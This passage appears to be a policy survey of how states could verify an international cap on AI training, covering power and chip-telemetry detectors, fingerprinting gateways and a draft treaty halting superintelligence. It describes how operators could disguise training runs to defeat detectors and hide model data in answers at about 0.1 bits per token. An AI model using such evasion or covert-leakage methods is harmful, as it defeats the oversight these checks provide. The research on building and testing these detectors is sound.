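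Hiding a site also creates witnesses, because people have to dig the tunnel, divert the electricity and explain the missing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers stricter agreements, recommends secure channels for these people to report what they know and searches of financial data for unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also suggests sting operations, in which investigators try to recruit people for a fictitious secret project and see who accepts. A government could use these methods against its own companies, but it is less likely to let a rival use them on its territory and very unlikely to use them against a project it ordered itself.

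### How long the equipment would take

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assume unfavourable conditions for this estimate, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, training methods improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the rules would also cover.

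They expect new security features in chips to take years, because companies would have to design the chips, manufacture them and replace a large part of the existing stock. Separate devices such as network monitors might take only several months of concentrated work. That sounds optimistic for a complete system, because workers would have to install the devices in every large data centre in both countries, and the two governments would have to build a neutral data centre that neither could corrupt. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreeing on trustworthy computers for the neutral centre could take years.

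Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless more hopeful about an agreement made in a hurry. They think that within a year governments could register chips, count them in person and limit the connections between groups of chips. They allow one to five years for partial re-running, and two to five for secure devices that monitor each chip and destroy it if someone tampers with them. Until the equipment is ready, inspectors could instead enter data centres and, if necessary, read the code.

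The two reports disagree mostly about how much access governments would grant inspectors. With enough access, inspectors can do the job of verification devices that do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, perhaps after a disaster. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even if every country guarded its secrets closely, and close secrecy seems the more realistic assumption about the United States and China at present.

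Both estimates start from when the work is funded. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the technical problems had received little or no attention. They list $4.1 million in grants during 2024, about the price of 137 H100s, for secure devices attached to chips. Further grants of $2 million to $10 million for related hardware were due to follow.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

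Daley argues that even good equipment could make an agreement harder to reach, because the same records reveal both cheating and secrets. A series of harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory starts large experiments and when its clusters break down. An analyst could learn more by combining the totals with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side might also store the records and re-examine them in five years with much better AI.

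A government that fears spying will hand over less information. Its rival will then be less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home will use the uncertainty to demand closer inspection. Closer inspection increases the fear of spying, so the government will disclose even less. Better analysis can make this worse because it helps inspectors extract secrets as well as catch cheating.

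Supporters of confidential checks can reply that an inspector does not need to see the records if a sealed computer examines them and releases only a yes or no. Daley accepts part of this. He wants each monitoring system to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but doubts that anyone has shown it would work against a hostile state.

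Even with the yes-or-no design, a rival would learn from the declaration when a large run will begin, and the agreement would have no purpose without the declaration. Intelligence agencies would also keep combining whatever they learn from other sources, which no treaty device can prevent.

A "no" causes the most trouble because it might mean a secret training run, a faulty sensor or a company that uses its chips inefficiently. To find out which, the secretariat would need more records or a visit, and the country would have to reveal some of what the sealed computer was protecting. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for an explanation, then investigating one part of the site, and only later demanding wider access or a temporary halt. The governments could agree on these steps beforehand, so that a single bad reading would not expose a whole data centre to inspection.

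The number of such disputes would depend on the accuracy of the compute account. If honest companies regularly left a tenth of their chip-hours unexplained, inspectors would constantly have to ask intrusive questions. If the unexplained share were 1 percent, they would seldom need to. Better meters could therefore spare honest operators many of the most revealing visits, although Daley is right that better monitoring can also expose more.

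## Experiments in detecting what a data centre is computing

If inspectors could recognise a training run from its electricity use, they would not need to read the company's code, data or records. Analog sensors are one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, but until 2026 there was little evidence on how well they would work against an operator trying to conceal its activity. Researchers have since tested them on single chips, on small machines and in simulation. The sensors can usually detect training, but they are much worse at measuring how much computing has taken place.

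### The rhythm of a training run

A large training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. Each chip processes its share of the data, which takes a lot of power, and then exchanges corrections to the model's weights with the other chips. The chips do little calculation during the exchange, so their power use drops. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so their power use rises and falls at the same time.

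Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle of calculation and exchange to study its effect on electricity grids. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used the model to study inspections. In the model, a cycle lasts about a second, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of that time, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. The drop can be much sharper on an individual chip, and *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of an H100 whose power falls by 80 percent within milliseconds.

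The power use of a service that answers users' questions fluctuates without a regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software regroups them at every step.

Training and inference also produce different network traffic. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training as sending several medium-to-large flows of data at once, and inference as sending small to medium messages that have to arrive quickly. *NIXT* (2026) found that a few kinds of exchange made up most of the traffic between chips in training runs on up to 2,048 H100s.

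### Four ways of listening

Four studies from 2026 looked for signs of training at different distances from the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around one chip's supply cables to sort its work into training, inference and everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already report about themselves.

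| Measurement | Hardware | Work tested | Detection | False alarms | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a whole facility | Simulated data centre | A large training run or a user service, each alongside eight small training jobs | At least 96% of undisguised runs | 1% of observations | 5 minutes |
| Current, sorted by type of work | One H200 | 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | Part of the other 3% | 5 seconds |
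| Current, compared with declared work | One H200 | 23.4 hours of a small language model and some non-AI tasks | All 188 hidden episodes of training | One in 8.8 hours | 3 seconds (median) |
| The chips' own readings | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others | 98.2% of observations classified correctly | 3.06% of observations without training | 5 to 30 seconds |

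### A meter on the building

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency can easily miss it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a test caught 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of runs with moderate drift. A method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, which follows a faint tone as its pitch changes, caught 96 percent of runs even with the largest drift they tried.

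The meter does not have to be exotic, but it has to take a reading at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, it blurred the cycle and detection fell to 32 percent. An ordinary electricity meter that records totals every few minutes would be too slow to measure the cycle.

All of this evidence is synthetic, because companies keep measurements of their facilities private. The model of training is based on published data, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference and have not checked it against a real service. Measuring a single chip is a poor substitute for measuring a facility. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew about 370 watts, and the training rhythm changed this by only a few watts because the chip had no others to wait for.

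Operators can also remove the signal through ordinary engineering, since they have reason to smooth large power swings that can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the training pulses on a real cluster. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* would spread each change in power draw over thirty seconds or more. Inspectors could place a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest, but this would not work for every kind of smoothing. An agreement would therefore need rules on power equipment that most companies install for innocent reasons.

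Grid operators might notice a training run that spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, simulated a grid with three AI data centres and used the one-second readings that substations already collect. Their index shows how closely demand at the sites moves together. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, then

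index = (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

Independent sites score one-third, and perfectly correlated sites score one. A correlation of 0.7 gives a score of 0.8. The method detects shared movement whatever its cause, so a high score would only be a reason to ask questions.

### A probe on the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second, trained a program on recordings of some language models and tested it on recordings of others. The program was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent if it had guessed "training" every time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when they kept only one reading in 256. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, because memory speed limits this step and the current fluctuates less.

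Kimpson built the detector without needing any examples of training. The inspector first records the declared work on the operator's own chip, and the detector then flags anything that looks different. In the main test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, including some lasting only five seconds.

The false-alarm result is weaker than the 8.8 hours of declared work suggest, because the chip was idle for most of that time and served simulated users for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

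This approach also depends heavily on the first recording. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, the alarm may sound almost continuously whenever the chip does that work, but at least everyone can see that something is wrong. Other errors in the recording make the detector too tolerant. In one such case it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so its output looked the same as it would with an honest operator. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with training they know about. They should also record on several days, because a detector based on a short recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

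A good probe may also collect information that a company wants to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, as well as users' text. A company that refuses to show inspectors its code may also object to a probe that takes 10 million readings a second. A slower meter on the building should reveal less. Alternatively, a sealed computer could analyse the probe's readings and release only the result.

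### The chips' own readings

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. A more detailed monitoring tool that other researchers have tried increases running time by at least 1,200 percent.

Training shows up in these readings partly because training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as reading one. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move this energy use around but cannot avoid it without giving up the training.

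When they trained their program on eight models of Nvidia chip and tested it on a ninth, it also recognised undisguised work at least 99.4 percent of the time. This suggests that it may work on new Nvidia chips, but the study did not include chips from Google or Huawei.

The main weakness is that the operator's software relays the readings and could falsify them. To prevent this, the chip would need protected measurement circuits, as well as the secure boot and signing keys described in the previous section. A probe outside the chip avoids the problem, but inspectors would have to install one on every chip they wanted to monitor, and would also have to stop the operator from tampering with the probes.

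*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third option for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Inspectors would give the chip small test problems and time how long it takes to solve them, since a busy chip responds differently from an idle one. The timings could help show how heavily an operator is using the chip, but they are a less direct way to find out what it is doing.

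### Detection when the operator resists

The research teams also tried to defeat their own detectors. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the program to recognise them. The program always caught disguises it had been trained on, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest unfamiliar ones, which exploited knowledge of how it worked.

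Gargiulo and Kulp tested their program on training disguised in four ways. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, even when it had not learned that disguise, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at this weakness raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. But they chose the rule after studying the disguise, which a treaty inspector may not be able to do.

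The strongest of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated hid training in 73 percent of five-minute observations. By combining observations, they caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, but about one run in eight would probably have escaped detection however long they watched.

Disguising a training run takes a lot of extra compute, which may deter an operator even when detection is uncertain. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the models for which they report a figure. The strongest simulated disguise needed 93 percent more compute to train a small language model to the same standard. With that much extra compute, a secret run that would normally take a month on 10,000 chips would take almost two months. But nobody has measured the extra compute needed for a frontier model, and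 a government with a large budget could spend far longer than these researchers did looking for a more efficient disguise.

### Thousands of clusters, every day

Suppose inspectors watch 2,000 clusters, and two of them are secretly training a large model. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day. If each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the honest clusters produce

1,998 × 288 × 0.01 ≈ 5,750 false alarms a day

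No inspectorate could investigate that many. The problem is worse if a program judges each chip separately. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent and a new judgment every 30 seconds, one compliant cluster of 10,000 chips would set off about 880,000 false alarms a day.

Inspectors would therefore have to combine many observations before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their day-long test, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. At that rate, 2,000 clusters would cause about three false alarms a day. If the two guilty operators used the strongest disguise, the test would detect an average of 1.7 of them by the end of the first day. More than half of that day's alarms would still be false, as would almost all later ones.

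Three alarms a day is about 1,100 a year, too many for a visit each time. Most would have to lead to a written question, a check of the logs or a second sensor, with a visit only if suspicion remained.

The simulation may underestimate how often honest operators would trigger false alarms. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm every time it ran. Observing for longer would only strengthen the false detection. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by keeping a list of signals that come from their own instruments. Inspectors could keep a list of the regular signals that ordinary work produces at each data centre, though they would need access to the site to compile it.

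### Why power is a poor measure of computing

A rhythm can show that a cluster is training a model. It does not show how large the training run is, and the compute accounts described in the previous section depend on that figure. Power readings seem a natural way to find out, since every operation uses energy:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The inspector knows only the left side of the equation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the other quantities vary on A100 chips. The energy for the same kind of 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. If 219 megajoules remain after the inspector subtracts the overhead, the chips could have done 10²⁰ operations at the higher energy or about 2 × 10²⁰ at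 the lower. A more accurate meter would not help, because both amounts of work could use the same energy.

Kimpson and colleagues expressed the uncertainty as a percentage of the chip's full-speed capacity. In an experiment, they made two runs use the same total energy, even though one included extra work equal to 41 percent of that capacity. They calculated that the meter readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one.

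The upper figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden work multiplies zeros, which would not train anything. Realistic AI work used about five times as much energy per operation. Inspectors could also repeat the declared work on their own chips and measure its energy use. This lowers the limit to 34 percent, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead lower it to 5.9 percent. But repeating the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed the operator's chip ran at, which they have no deployable way to check yet. Without such a check, the limit stays at about 100 percent.

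These results are for single chips, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for a cluster. If even the lowest figure applied to a cluster of 10,000 chips, the unexplained capacity would equal 590 chips. Under an agreement like Daley's, a power meter would have to work alongside chip counts, logs and partial re-running.

### A gateway for all traffic

Inspectors could instead focus on what leaves the cluster. A secretly trained model is of limited use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would calculate cryptographic fingerprints of all the data passing through and send inspectors only the fingerprints.

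The company would keep the data. Later, inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random, and the company would send the matching data to a secure facility, where the computation would be re-run. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

The gateway would not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters in the optical fibres would give each side a copy of the light, so the company could confirm that only fingerprints reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the gateway was handling the traffic correctly. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the equipment needed. The gateway would also standardise the timing and addressing of messages so that neither side could use them to pass on secrets.

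Small leaks would remain because a repeated AI calculation may not match the original exactly. An operator could use this uncertainty to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have already released software that does this.

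The gateway still needs to be tested in real hardware, which a small team of engineers could probably build in a few months. It would also require guards and inspections to make sure the cluster had no other outside connection, such as a hidden radio.

### From test bench to treaty

The largest machines in the four studies had eight chips, while a treaty would apply to clusters of thousands. The larger scale may partly help inspectors. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training when it ran on several chips at once, because the chips had to communicate and each left its own traces. It is unknown whether this holds for 10,000 chips that share power and cooling equipment.

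Mixed and unfamiliar work is a more immediate problem. Kimpson tested two programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had published on new recordings from the same model of chip. One mislabelled every recording of a chip reading users' prompts as training. The other made this mistake 2.4 percent of the time but completely missed one run in which training was hidden beside inference. The two teams had set up their recording equipment differently, which may explain some of the errors, but inspectors in two countries would face differences at least as large. A commercial data centre may also run dozens of models for thousands of customers, and Kimpson's method would need a recording of every kind of work.

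Inspectors in China would encounter Huawei chips, which none of these programs has been trained on. They would need samples of undisguised training and inference on those chips, probably with the manufacturer's help, and would have to make sure that the samples were genuine. Both governments would also want to examine the sensors, China to prevent spying and the inspecting government to prevent tampering.

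Some of this work could begin without a treaty. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware. If a company lent them a real cluster for a few weeks, they would probably learn more than they would from another round of simulations.

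## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence by capping training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants governments to ban large training runs, whereas Daley's agreement would let companies train models of any size as long as their governments declared the work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty to establish MIRI's ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is the most detailed proposal so far for a capability limit between states, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to it.

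The ban would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the treaty would presume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

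According to the paper proposing the treaty, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, far above the risks that governments accept from nuclear power. The case for the treaty depends heavily on this number, which nobody can measure. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a million will find most of the measures below out of proportion.

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, and Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had suggested that companies pause together when tests revealed dangerous abilities. The MIRI team also helped write *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft treaty for the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits but a different governing body.

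### What a company could still train

Companies could freely carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP. They would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and larger runs would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and without this lower cap their owners could keep improving them.

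The cap is a tenth of the European reporting threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times the compute the cap would allow.

Suppose an American company owns 10,000 H100s and has already trained the model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier example. The standard estimate (6 × parameters × tokens) gives these results for its next plans:

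| Plan | Training compute | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 1 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free |
| New model, 20 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval |
| New model, 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned |
| Train the existing model on 30 billion more tokens | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
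| Train the existing model on 100 billion more tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The company could keep running its existing model for customers, but it could not train another of the same size. Its chips would reach the training cap in 28 hours if they ran at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume. Most of the cluster would therefore be useful only for inference.

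To train the model with 20 billion parameters, the company would first have to show its code and data to the treaty's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. The secretariat could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Chinese inspectors would thus see how an American company trains its models. Sealed computers and neutral data centres would avoid giving them that access.

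The secretariat could exempt some work from the cap, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The definitions leave it unclear whether several runs on the same model would count together. Inspectors could refuse permission for a suspicious series of medium-sized runs, but would not see runs below 10²² FLOP.

### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap.

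The example company could leave its 10,000 chips where they are and let inspectors monitor them. If it also had three servers with eight H100s each in an office, it would have to move them to a monitored data centre, though it would still own them and could use them remotely. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any registered chip, and it could not throw away a broken one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

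Governments would have 120 days to register all these clusters. The appendix to the draft contains a more realistic schedule:

| Chips in the cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time needed to reach the cap | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, governments would find most clusters just before the clusters could complete a banned run. But the smallest ones would miss the legal deadline by many months, and these times hold only if nobody combines several unregistered clusters.

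Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. China claims Taiwan, the main chip producer, as its territory, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

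Inspectors at the monitored sites could use cameras, sensors, slow network connections and the other methods described earlier. If these were not good enough, the owners would have to switch the chips off. The sensors that researchers tested in 2026 fit this treaty better than Daley's agreement, because they are better at detecting training than at measuring its size. However, the treaty would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, where suspicion would be greatest.

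### Why the cap needs limits on research

A fixed cap, like the thresholds in existing law, would become less strict each year as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap will be worth

10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP

at today's efficiency. Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, close to the estimate by Epoch AI's researchers. At that rate, the example company could legally match its 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model after 3.3 years. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggests that *r* might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with abilities that others have already reached. The company would then need less than eleven months.

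Unregistered chips would also become more dangerous. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10²² FLOP in a week. That week's work would achieve as much as 10²⁴ FLOP does today after 4.2 years if *r* is 3, or after 13 months if *r* is 60. Governments could lower the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

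Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to almost two years of normal progress.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. The secretariat would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, though, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

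American law has had a similar rule since 1946. It treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such restrictions violate free speech.

### Checking what researchers are doing

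A secret research project is harder to find than a large training run because it needs fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power than eight H100s provide, so researchers could have developed them without registering any chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers would need a bigger cluster to find out which.

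Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the limits: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching known organisations, five for monitoring registered chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem most likely to expose a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

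For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only if it found a prohibited method. The system would have to resist attempts to trick it, and inspectors would need proof that the company had shown it everything.

Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code of every approved training run. A secret team might discover a more efficient algorithm using eight chips, but it would need a large cluster to benefit from it, and almost all large clusters would be monitored. This check fails if the team has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

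The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that several hundred of them are critical to progress. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

These estimates assume that people do the research. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would have to control what companies ask their models to do, for instance by scanning requests or letting chips run only approved models. Both methods would miss a model copied onto unregistered chips.

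### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and every decision would need both to agree. The head of the secretariat could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council approved. The version on the book's website has a council of 15 countries that decides most questions by majority.

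This change matters most for inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to open such a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the council had approved the inspection. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

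Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by giving the Chinese and US governments everything the secretariat learns, so that each can reach its own conclusions. Vetoing an inspection would also look like an admission of guilt. But each government would most fear a hidden data centre in the other's country, and the formal procedure cannot force either of them to let inspectors in.

### Enforcement by treaty and by threatened sabotage

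The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the rules, so enforcement would fall largely to individual governments. Any member with credible evidence that someone was breaking the limits to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These should normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or time was short, the member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, and the council would review it afterwards.

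Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it is very unlikely to accept an American strike on one of its data centres just because it had signed a treaty that allowed it. Against the two most important members, the realistic penalties are sanctions, covert sabotage and the threat to resume training.

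In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on similar threats without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on its data centres. They argue that the great powers are already roughly in this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

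Deterrence of this kind does not require a signed treaty or a shared secretariat, and it lets ordinary AI development continue. But a threat works best when both sides know what will trigger it. Without an agreed limit, Washington might see a computing cluster as a bid for dominance while Beijing considers it an ordinary business investment. In April 2025, MIRI published an analysis of the changes this approach would need to deter reliably.

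A treaty would set a numerical cap on training and provide regular evidence about who was exceeding it, which should make attacks by mistake less likely. The low cap would also leave governments time to react. The example company could exceed it in 28 hours, too fast for any government to respond, but would need about 42 days to repeat the training of its largest existing model. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

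### How the cap would end

Scher and colleagues would keep the treaty in force indefinitely. They suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, or making AI reliably do what people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods worked, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. The draft leaves the exact conditions open.

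Older treaties offer little guidance on when a treaty should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed eight treaty regimes, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, with notice periods ranging from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

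Finke compares several ways to decide when to raise a compute cap:

| Raise the cap when ... | Tracks the real danger? | Easy to verify? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Poorly | Yes | Companies can prepare to race on the expiry date |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Moderately | Yes | Someone could stage incidents to keep the cap |
| A joint global AI project exists | Moderately | Yes | The project might never start, or become too powerful |
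| Safety research and preparations are good enough | Well | Moderately | Experts disagree about what would be enough |

The option that follows the danger most closely is the hardest to define, so Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. This gives governments time to learn, but a member that wanted to resume training could refuse to extend the cap. Under MIRI's draft, the limits would stay in place until both the United States and China agreed to change them.

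The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking machines before it left. Finke recommends four months' notice because a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to train at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest builders have completed a frontier facility in about four months, so members that had to wait a year might fall behind. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study had notice periods longer than four months.

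The better choice depends on how well the members control the supply of chips. If outsiders cannot get chips, a short notice period mainly helps a member that wants to race, and Finke would then drop the withdrawal clause. If they can, few governments would sign a treaty that bound them for a year. Under either proposal, a rule that the departing country must surrender its chips would be hard to enforce against the United States or China.

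### Whether governments are running out of time

A government unwilling to sign such a treaty today may want one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that it may be too late by then, and describes 15 developments that could make a ban harder or impossible. Five of them are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches that need much less compute, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

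Creating a dangerous model would be a turning point because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up the development of more dangerous ones. By that standard, companies' progress in automating their own research may already have reduced the time left for a cap on training to work.

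There is strong evidence that efficiency is improving, but published estimates of yearly progress range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The evidence on chips is mostly qualitative. Smuggling continues and small countries are acquiring more chips, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. Old chips also wear out, which would help a government that controlled the supply of new ones.

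Barnett points out that the number of missing chips matters more than their share. If inspectors found 99.9 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those chips were as fast as H100s and someone could connect them, a training run could reach the treaty's cap in 14 hours.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, as Barnett acknowledges, so governments cannot tell how much time they have left, if any. Barnett recommends measures that would be useful even if governments never imposed a ban, such as tracking chips, restricting exports of chipmaking machines, developing ways to monitor chips and exchanging information with China. These measures require much smaller sacrifices than a halt, so they can be justified even if the chance of extinction is below 10 percent.

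### Costs and objections

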